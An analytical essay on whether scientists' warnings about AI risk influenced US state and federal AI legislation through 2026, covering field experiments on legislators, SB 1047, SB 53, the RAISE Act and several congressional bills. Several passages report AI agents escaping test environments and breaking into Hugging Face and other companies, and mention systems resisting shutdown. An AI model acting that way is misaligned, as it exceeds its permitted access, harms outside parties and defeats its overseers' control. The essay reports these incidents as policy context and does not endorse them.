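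### Longer contact with researchers

Zelizer met each legislator once. In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) tested a longer relationship in the US Congress. They randomly divided 96 congressional offices into two groups and gave one group support from the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a service that connects legislators and their staff with researchers, in this case on policy for children and families.

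The offices with this support did not introduce more bills on children and families than the others. But they were more than 20 percent more likely to use the language of research and evidence in the bills they wrote, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*. Their staff also reported valuing research more as a way to understand problems. Someone would have to read the bills to tell whether the researchers improved them or only taught the staff to use researchers' vocabulary.

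Some of the same researchers ran another trial in 2020 and 2021, reported in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023). They emailed research fact sheets to a random selection of state legislators on health committees and studied the legislators' public posts. Those who received the fact sheets used more research language but posted less about the need to produce new evidence. This is a problem for Hinton, whose main request on loss of control is for more research, because a legislator who has just read a confident summary may think scientists already have the answer.

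In experiments published in 2021, Jonas Hjort and colleagues tested whether research findings change policy in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs when they heard them. In another, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters.

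This is the best evidence that politicians may act on what they learn. But a mayor can order reminder letters without a vote in Congress, and the letters cost little and bring in money. To pass a bill, a US senator who accepts everything Hinton says still needs majorities in both chambers and a president who won't veto it.

### Hearings as performances

In all of these experiments, researchers gave legislators information in private, whereas voters can watch a hearing. In 1974 the political scientist David Mayhew argued that members of Congress who want to be re-elected benefit from taking popular positions in public, whether or not any law follows. On this view, a senator goes to a hearing on AI to be filmed denouncing the technology companies, and uses the witness's testimony to support the criticism.

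Park's *A Lab Experiment on Committee Hearings* turns the idea into a model that people can play as a game. One player, who represents the whole legislature, chooses between two policies that are equally likely to be the right one. Before that choice, a committee made up of a chair and a minority member can hold a hearing. The chair invites two witnesses and the minority member invites one. For each invitation, they choose either an advocate, who always argues for the same side, or a neutral expert, who is right 80 percent of the time.

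Without a neutral expert, the legislature picks the right policy half the time. One expert raises this to 80 percent. A second adds nothing on average, because the two either agree, so the first would have been enough, or disagree and cancel each other out. A third raises the chance to 89.6 percent.

Inviting an advocate, however, brings a member a political reward, *q*. The members may also disagree about policy, which Park measures by *d*, from 0 for full agreement to 1 for complete opposition. Neither of them will call a neutral expert if

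0.3 × (1 − *d*/2) ≤ *q*

Members who fully agree benefit whenever the legislature chooses the right policy, so the first expert is worth the full 0.3 to each of them. Completely opposed members benefit only when the right policy is also their favourite, which happens half the time, so the first expert is worth only 0.15 to each of them. If an advocate brings a reward of 0.2, members who fully agree should call one expert, while completely opposed members should call none and make speeches.

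Park had 135 students play the game for 40 rounds. They looked for a prize hidden in one of two boxes and received money for some of the points they won. A correct choice was usually worth 100 points, and a hearing took 20 points from each committee member. The table shows her five versions of the game.

| Reward for each advocate | Committee members | Player who decides | Neutral experts invited, out of three witnesses | Chairs who held a hearing |
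|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agree | Neutral | 2.99 | 94% |
| 20 points | Agree | Neutral | 1.15 | 97% |
| 20 points | Opposed | Neutral | 0.40 | 98% |
| 10 points | Opposed | Neutral | 0.70 | 73% |
| 10 points | Opposed | Shares the chair's preference | 0.17 | 25% |

In the third version, chairs almost always held hearings but rarely invited anyone who could tell them where the prize was. The number of hearings on AI is therefore a poor measure of how much Congress is learning about it.

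The model also implies that a minority facing a somewhat hostile legislature does better to call a neutral expert, because the legislature may still listen to one but won't listen to an advocate for the minority's side. No witness will help if the majority has already made up its mind. Otherwise, a Republican who thinks the new Democratic majority exaggerates the dangers of AI would do better to call an impartial scientist than a lobbyist.

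Park argues that real politicians would follow her predictions more closely than students do, because they calculate better. That may be true, but the students cared about advocates because she paid them to. The experiment therefore shows that people grandstand when they are rewarded for it, but not how much members of Congress gain from it. She later studied transcripts of 12,820 House hearings from 1997 to 2016 and found more grandstanding among members who had little power to legislate, such as the minority when the other party controlled the whole government. Members who give fiery speeches at AI hearings may therefore be doing so because they have little power to legislate on AI.

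Evidence from real hearings gives a more favourable picture of Congress. In LegBranch's *Evaluating Congress's information processing capacity*, the political scientists Bryan Jones, Jonathan Lewallen and Sean Theriault classify about 22,000 hearings as "positional" if every witness took the same side, or "exploratory" if the committee heard a range of opinion or neutral analysis. On average, 69 percent were exploratory. The share was close to 55 percent for education and commerce, and at least 75 percent for defence and energy. Hearings on science and technology have become less one-sided over time.

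Members invite many witnesses who might contradict them, which suggests that they don't hold hearings only to perform. But a balanced hearing doesn't guarantee that members learn anything, and they can learn a good deal from a one-sided one. The July 2023 hearing with Bengio, Russell and Amodei would probably count as positional because all three wanted regulation, but a senator who listened carefully could have learned how people might lose control of AI.

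### What legislators have said they believe about AI

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, January 2026) reports a survey of state legislators' views on AI. The survey ran in late 2021 and early 2022, before Hinton left Google and before most legislators had heard of loss of control, so it gives a rough baseline for judging later change.

The researchers invited 7,355 legislators and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2 percent. People interested in AI were probably more likely to reply, and Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators. Of the respondents, 65 percent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no clear difference between the parties. When asked to choose, 73 percent called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, and the rest thought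 those risks would not be too hard to address. Careful management of AI is hard to oppose, and 96 percent supported it.

The parties disagreed about what to do. Two thirds of the Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of the Republicans. Republicans were also about 31 points less supportive of giving the government more staff and expertise in AI. These legislators already accepted that AI carried risks, so only telling them that it was dangerous would have done little to reduce their disagreement.

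In the survey, legislators ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them. On ethical and social questions about AI, both Democrats and Republicans ranked academics and think tanks second on average, which gives scientists an advantage over most other groups. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did.

Two Colorado laws seem to fit this. In 2021 a bill on how insurers use AI passed on a party-line vote after hearings with industry and civil rights groups but no academics. A year later six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition, and more Republicans voted for it. The academics' support could explain the extra Republican votes, but so could the topics debated. The insurance debate centred on racial discrimination, which already divided the parties, while the facial recognition debate covered several other problems.

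The survey can't show what legislators have learned from the pioneers since it was conducted. Measuring that would require asking the same legislators the same questions before and after a session with Hinton or Bengio. The accounts of Hinton's briefing in Washington and his talk in Dublin consist of what attendees said as they left.

### From veterans' bills to superintelligence

Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on a famous dispute like Obamacare. He chose a subject that faced almost no opposition. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and only one of his bills drew any votes against it. By contrast, a senator who finds Hinton convincing will soon hear from companies with a lot of money at stake and from colleagues who worry about China.

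AI has also become more partisan since these experiments. Jacobson and colleagues describe how legislators cooperated at first because AI was not a partisan issue, but found this harder as lobbying grew more coordinated and proposals became stricter. In Idaho in 2019, the sponsor of a bill on software that helps decide who gets bail dropped a requirement that the software be free of bias. The legislature then agreed unanimously to open the software to public inspection. If AI safety follows the same pattern, a briefing that ends by asking for openness, such as Painter's, may persuade more sceptics than one that ends by asking for a ban.

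A Nobel laureate like Hinton will draw more people than a caucus aide, and they will take an alarming claim more seriously when he makes it. But many of them will already know his views, so he may have less to add. Zelizer's briefer worked for a group with members from both parties and took no side on the bills, whereas Hinton now asks for regulation and came in September as Sanders's guest. Theories of how legislators learn predict that they trust information most when it comes from someone who shares their aims. A Republican senator might therefore learn more about loss of control from an unknown aide to a Republican colleague than from Hinton.

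There is also reason to expect larger effects than Zelizer found. Legislators who have hardly thought about how AI systems pursue goals have a lot to learn, and one clear example may teach them most of what they need. A pioneer's briefing could therefore teach them a lot even if it barely changes their votes. The existing experiments can't separate these two effects, because none tested what legislators knew about a contested danger.

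### A study that could settle it

US state legislators would suit such a study best, because there are more than 7,000 of them and several states are already passing AI laws. A neutral host, such as the conference of state legislatures where Hinton spoke in July 2026, could invite them to a session on AI and randomly assign them to three groups. The first would watch Hinton give a ten-minute talk, and the second would watch an unknown AI researcher deliver the same script. The third would attend a session on another subject and receive the AI briefing six months later. The same trained assistant would answer questions in the first two groups, so that only the speaker would differ.

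Everyone would take a short test beforehand, two weeks later and after six months. It should cover mechanisms, such as why a system might resist shutdown, and the limits of the evidence. To avoid rewarding agreement with Hinton, it should also cover the fact that his estimate of 10 to 20 percent is a personal judgement and that LeCun rejects the argument. The researchers would also record which AI bills each legislator supported, including bills to loosen the rules, since a better-informed legislator might want less regulation.

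The necessary size depends on the effect. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who give a correct answer without and with the briefing, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The number 7.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is none. The table's 40 percent starting rate is a guess. The last row uses Zelizer's results.

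| Outcome | Without briefing | With briefing | Legislators in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can explain resistance to shutdown | 40% | 60% | 95 |
| Can explain resistance to shutdown | 40% | 55% | 170 |
| Cosponsors a particular bill | 8.1% | 13.5% | 515 |

Congress has only 535 voting members, too few to detect an effect as large as the one Zelizer found on a single bill, even if all of them took part. Zelizer could detect the effect with 76 legislators because he studied 16 bills, and an AI study could also follow several bills at once. To test for a change in knowledge, 170 legislators in each group would be a sensible target.

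Influence between colleagues and dropout both raise that number. Zelizer found signs that briefings also influenced colleagues who worked closely with the legislators he had met, so the organisers should put office-mates in the same group. If legislators share offices in pairs and think somewhat alike, this adds about a fifth to each group, bringing it to 204. If a fifth of the legislators then never complete the later tests, each group must start with 255, or 765 across the three groups.

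That is about a tenth of all state legislators, and an email invitation to a survey on AI brought in only 2 percent. No legislator refused Zelizer's meetings, probably because a caucus inside the legislature arranged them. The study would need similar partners from both parties in perhaps a dozen states, and some months of work before anyone watched a talk.

The comparison between the two speakers would be the most useful to organisers. If legislators learn as much from the unknown researcher as from Hinton, dozens of trained scientists could give the briefings, and Hinton would do better to speak at sessions that people attend only because he is there. If his listeners remember more after six months, his fame justifies the effort of booking him. If neither group does better than the third, the organisers should change the briefing before inviting anyone else.

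## Testing whether the warnings changed the law

To find out why a particular law passed, researchers use process tracing. They check whether the timing, content and documents are what they would expect if each step in a causal claim had happened. A field experiment can't show whether Hinton changed a law, because there is only one Congress and no way to observe 2026 without him.

### Four tests

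A warning can only cause a decision that comes after it, so timing can rule out a claim that a warning changed the law. It does little to confirm one, because by 2026 the pioneers had been warning legislators for three years and almost every AI bill came after one of their warnings. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera called this kind of check a hoop test.

The content of the law is more informative. It suggests that the warnings had an effect if it includes what the scientists asked for, ideally something that few other people wanted. An unusual number or phrase is the best evidence, since two people rarely come up with the same one independently.

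Lawmakers may also say why they acted. Politicians like to thank experts, so the value of such a statement depends on how likely they were to make it anyway:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the credit if the scientists mattered) / (chance of the credit if they didn't)

A bill sponsor's thanks to "experts" are weak evidence that scientists changed the bill, because sponsors they didn't influence might thank them too. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 25 percent chance that scientists changed the bill. If 90 percent of influenced sponsors and 60 percent of others would thank experts, the thanks raise that probability to 33 percent. Sponsors less often name a scientist and the clause that came from her, but doing so is stronger evidence. If 30 percent of influenced sponsors and 3 percent of others would do it, the probability rises from 25 to 77 percent. The percentages in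 this example are guesses.

The last test is to find a place where legislators heard the same warning but the bill did not become law. Whatever differed between that place and the one that enacted the law may be the real cause.

### California's veto and the law that followed

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill's official sponsors included the campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 public statement on the risk of extinction from AI that Hinton and Bengio signed.

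In August, Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote an open letter supporting the bill as the bare minimum for effective regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, so there were AI pioneers on both sides. Zoe Lofgren, who had mentioned existential risks at a hearing in Congress, objected that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected known ones. Anthropic was unenthusiastic at first but concluded after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

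The legislature passed the bill the scientists wanted, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He accepted their warning, at least in public, and agreed with Wiener in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected, however, that the bill covered only large, expensive models, so it would miss small models used for something dangerous and might make the public feel safer than it was.

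Newsom then asked Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the computer scientist Jennifer Chayes to lead an advisory group. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and cited Bengio's International AI Safety Report as part of its evidence. Wiener put many of their recommendations into a new bill, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed before Newsom signed it, exactly a year after the veto. Newsom said the bill balanced safety with the growth of the industry.

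New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025, with Hinton's and Bengio's support, would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to SB 53. The table gives the main differences, and the two laws' starting dates come from Tam, in *United States*.

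| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, with the governor's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
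| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of mass harm | Yes | No | No |
| Largest fine | 10% of the computing cost of training, 30% for repeats | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Both laws easily pass the timing test but fail much of the content test. They omit the provisions that would have forced a company to stop something, such as the release ban and the shutdown requirement. The remaining provisions require companies to publish and report information.

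California's governor heard much the same warning in 2024 and 2025, but he vetoed the first bill and signed the second, SB 53, so the warning can't explain the difference. His stated objection to judging models by size doesn't explain it either, because SB 53 also applies only to developers of very large models. But SB 53 imposed lighter duties than the earlier bill, and companies opposed it less strongly. The advisers may have mattered too, since it is awkward for a governor to ignore a report he commissioned.

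The best case for the pioneers' influence in California is therefore indirect. Hinton and Bengio helped to make SB 1047 famous, and without that bill there would probably have been no veto, no advisory group and no SB 53. How much SB 53 achieves depends on how officials apply it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Cuéllar and others, 2026) argues that California's choices in applying the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

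### How one state's law reached the others

Hochul said that New York's RAISE Act built on California's framework while the federal government lagged behind. Illinois followed in 2026 and added annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to Tam. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three states' laws are based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The copying is easy to trace because the bills share numbers. The heaviest duties in SB 53 apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. Utah's HB 286 used both figures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The $500 million threshold also appears in a federal draft from June 2026. Hendrix reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) that analysts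 at the law firm DLA Piper thought this draft drew on the state laws.

The 10^26 figure goes back to President Biden's 2023 executive order, and nobody can trace it to Bengio, who had asked for a threshold without naming a number. The numbers are good evidence that legislators copy other legislators, but they provide little evidence of where the first legislator got the idea.

Utah failed to pass a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill passed a House committee without dissent, but on 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill went no further. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, so his party's voters evidently didn't punish him for the bill.

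Legislators in Utah and New York could read the same warnings from Hinton. The clearest difference between the states was that a Republican president could press Utah's Republican senate. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, signed her state's bill about a week after President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. But party doesn't explain everything. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, rejected Trump's order (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Colorado's Democratic governor replaced his state's AI law with a weaker one after xAI and the Justice Department sued, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

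### The order of events in Congress

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026 without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI admitted that its own agents had done it. The same day, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing frontier models before deployment (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 23 July, House members Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and their colleagues Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act.

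The break-in can't explain all three, because work on the FRONTIER Act began before it. Obernolte and Trahan's July bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft they had published on 4 June. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026), Trahan wrote that she was motivated by the announcement of how good Anthropic's model Mythos was at hacking.

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI's admission. Few offices write a bill that fast, so they had probably been preparing it already and used the news as a reason to introduce it. The bill's text supports this. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and used a model OpenAI had not released. If the attack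 had shaped the bill, the sponsors would surely have written it to cover that attack.

On 3 September, Sanders and Casar announced their plan to ban superintelligence, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A few days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade". On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him. Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra briefed members of Congress on 16 September. Sanders and Casar presented the full bill a week later.

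Neither Coxon nor the briefing can have prompted the bill, because its sponsors had already announced it. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders introduced it on 3 September, though he seems to have published only a summary that day.

Coxon's warning affected what legislators talked about. Sanders cited it in his invitation to the briefing. On the day of the briefing, about 20 advocacy groups mentioned "multiple whistleblower accounts" in a letter asking senators for binding safety standards (published by ARI, 2026). An insider who gives up a well-paid job is a more surprising witness than a scientist who has repeated his warning for three years, and so probably gets more attention. But the House had only one week left before its election break, so even members whom Coxon had persuaded could do little in September except make statements.

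The senators' milder bipartisan bill also predates the briefing. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might introduce it as early as the following week. WLRN lists John Thune, the Republican majority leader, among those reviving it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What the timing rules out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Obernolte and Trahan publish their draft | | Hendrix |
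| 16–21 July | Hugging Face and OpenAI disclose the break-in | The break-in as the origin of the draft | Lau and colleagues |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act | | Broadband Breakfast |
| 3 September | Sanders and Casar announce their bill | | WLRN |
| By 9 September | Coxon resigns | Coxon as the origin of the Sanders–Casar bill | Curi |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development | | WLRN |
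| 16 September | Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra brief members | The briefing as the origin of the Sanders–Casar bill | Stan |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar unveil the full bill | | Associated Press |

### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid superintelligence permanently. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would need approval to deploy advanced systems. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could dissolve companies that broke it, which the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty".

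The briefing came between the announcement and the full bill, so it could still have changed the details. Judging by the sponsors' summaries, one detail did change. According to MeriTalk, the version of 3 September covered systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces the release of 23 September, which describes AI that exceeds people "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

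The later wording is better because the earlier definition could have banned existing products. A system that matches people at a broad range of tasks may already be on sale. One of the three speakers, or someone else, may have pointed this out to Sanders's staff, but an aide could also have noticed it. There is no public record of the briefing, so we can't tell which happened.

The pioneers' earlier work is a more plausible source for the bill. In October 2025 Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public supported it. Sanders interviewed Hinton at Georgetown the next month. Sanders and Casar's central demand is the same, except that their ban would be permanent.

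By September 2026 Hinton and Sanders were using opposite images. Hinton had compared regulation to a steering wheel. A week after hosting him, Sanders said that people racing towards a cliff should "hit the brakes", so he was clearly not just repeating Hinton.

Sanders also changed his account of why the bill was necessary. When he announced it, his office cited incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In the 23 September release he said, "Scientists have been clear: AI is an existential threat to humanity." He may have believed both all along, but a researcher who read only the second statement would overestimate the scientists' influence. The Associated Press reports that several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, also endorsed the bill.

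### Three bills at the end of the year

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI to consider by early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy's SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Testing before internal use would cover the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped. Developers would be liable when their models did unintended harm to outsiders. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a dangerous model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other rules would take 18 months to come into force. Kokotajlo sees an even chance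 that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. If he is right, Congress would have to pass the bill soon for those rules to take effect in time.

The bill's most unusual clause deals with AI that builds better AI. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or how much the company puts into developing them, and require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues call this the first bill to address the problem directly. That seems unfair to Sanders and Casar, since Casar had said in September that their bill would stop AI from developing new AI in place of people. But SAFE AI has a Republican sponsor, and it would let a regulator act without imposing a permanent ban.

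Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company released an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits, transparency and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed keeping any state law that protected people better. Obernolte, her Republican partner in July, had not formally joined the new version by early December.

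| | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main control | Binding safety standards | A licence before release | Published plans and outside review |
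| Limits on the pace of development | Yes | No | No |
| Closest earlier request | Amodei's embedded evaluators, Kokotajlo's limit on computing for AI research | Licences, from Altman, Bengio and Russell | Outside audits, from all the witnesses of July 2023 |

All of these requests came before the bills and match their content well, but the pioneers were rarely the only people who made them. Altman had asked senators for licences two months before Bengio did. Amodei's September essay prominently proposed having evaluators work inside the companies, though he wanted independent ones and SAFE AI would use the government's own. On 30 September, Kokotajlo had asked senators to make companies shift computing power away from AI research. That request was rarer, and the clause that lets CAISI limit "inputs" to development would allow it. Kokotajlo, a forecaster, made it in an open hearing, where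 any House aide could hear it.

### Whom the sponsors credit

Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy gave different reasons for SAFE AI when they published an outline of it on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs said that companies' models were breaking out of test environments and hacking other companies, and that Americans were rightly concerned. Beyer cited "recent AI incidents" and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts". Maloy, who cited neither incidents nor warnings, wanted companies to show that they had done their homework, and states such as Utah to be free to set their own safeguards.

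None of the three named a scientist. Beyer's remark gave only vague credit, the kind that raised the figure in the earlier example only from 25 to 33 percent. He added that they were still asking experts to comment on the text, so changes between the draft and the final bill may provide specific evidence of scientists' influence.

Schiff gave a fuller account in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He wrote on 13 September that he had spent four years learning from experts, companies and researchers, and had been hearing about the existential threat for years. He doubted that everyone in Congress had done the same. Of these sponsors, Schiff said most strongly that he had learned from long contact with specialists. But he represents California, where many of the companies are, and he thanked scientists and executives together.

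In the same post, Schiff called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. Amodei, who also liked the idea, had published his essay the day before. If Schiff got the idea from him, that month's best-documented case of an outsider's idea reaching a senator's plans began with a chief executive, though the evaluators in Schiff's eventual bill come from independent verification organisations. By 8 October Schiff was rejecting the industry's preference for policing itself, arguing that the profit motive made voluntary safeguards insufficient (MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*).

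### Counting attention

Legislators have talked more about AI. Stanford's AI Index counted 1,889 mentions of it in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, up 21 percent in a year. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), a technology trade association counted 1,134 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 (just under 12 percent) became law. A bill on fake images in elections and SB 53 are counted equally, and many of the bills had nothing to do with the dangers Hinton describes.

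Eleven bills from the Great American AI Act package cleared the House Science Committee in July 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte, who helped write them, called the process "frustratingly slow". Ten House members from both parties then urged their leaders to move faster, citing the agents that had escaped (ExecutiveGov, *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Counting hearings, committee votes or letters would make 2026 look like a great success, but Congress passed no law on frontier AI safety.

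A scientist's warning can get this kind of attention decades before Congress passes a law. On 23 June 1988 the NASA climate scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99 percent sure the warming of recent years was not natural variation. The New York Times put his testimony on its front page, and members of Congress soon introduced bills to cut emissions. The Senate approved a climate treaty in 1992, but it contained no binding limits on emissions. The House passed a limit on greenhouse gases in 2009, but the Senate did not. Congress enacted its first very large climate programme, based on subsidies, in 2022, 34 years after Hansen spoke. The comparison with AI is limited because AI companies are themselves asking for some regulation, which oil companies did not do in 1988, and because a 34-year delay would make an AI law useless if Hinton's deadline is anywhere near right.

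### Incidents and voters as rival causes

The incidents of summer 2026 explain the timing of much of what Congress did that autumn. Sanders, Jacobs, Beyer and Schiff all mentioned escaped or rogue AI systems. The pioneers had been giving similar warnings since 2023, but the long list of bills came only after agents had attacked real companies.

Warnings can also affect how legislators interpret incidents. Bengio's argument could have helped them see the Hugging Face attack as a system reaching its goal by forbidden means, rather than as an ordinary hack that better security would prevent. If the warnings had this effect, legislators' bills should address AI that pursues the wrong goal as well as hacking. SAFE AI does this through its rules on liability for unintended actions and on human oversight. The AI Kill Switch Act is weaker evidence of such an effect because it would not have covered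 the attack at all.

Public opinion had moved before the summer. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from earlier in 2026, 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to Hendrix. So the 64 percent who told AP-NORC in September that AI was developing too fast were probably not just reacting to Hugging Face. Trahan now argues that voters want guardrails and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to provide them, Hashim and colleagues report.

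Voters' opinions can't explain why one bill requires a licence and another an audit, because hardly any voter has a view on that. They better explain why members expect to be rewarded for proposing something. The pioneers may have helped form those opinions through years of interviews, and if so, some of the influence credited to voters is theirs. A poll can't separate Hinton's effect on opinion from that of a film, a lost job or a frightening headline.

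### Companies and the president

Companies have tried to influence Congress more directly than scientists have. In October Anthropic showed lawmakers a bill of its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, uses the same two figures to define catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, including California's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it was reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

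Amodei asked for more on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists his requests as safety tests, with government power to block a model, and perhaps a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy had published their outline eleven days earlier, so his request can't have prompted their bill. It could have influenced the draft text that followed within days. Comparing the draft's clause on the pace of development with the outline would help show whether it did.

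Companies don't always win. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, though much of the industry wanted one. In 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law after the trade association asked for a veto. SB 1047 remains the clearest case in which companies and scientists took opposite sides, and the scientists lost. SB 53, which at least one leading company could support, became law. Two bills are too few to prove a rule, but an organiser who brings a pioneer to a legislature should find out beforehand what the companies will accept.

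Trump has been the largest obstacle to a federal law. On 14 September he called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN. His officials helped stop Utah's bill, and he has favoured a voluntary accord with the companies. But he does not oppose all controls. In June his administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, CNA reports, and the White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Bengio, Russell and Amodei all asked for outside audits in 2023, so the deadline passes the tests of timing and content. However, it depends on the accord, which no court can enforce. Trump calls the arrangement self-policing and does not credit the scientists.

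The new Congress will make the president's opposition easier to measure. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Even if all of them support a bill, they need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a veto with every member voting would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. In early December, Maloy was the only Republican sponsoring any of the three bills.
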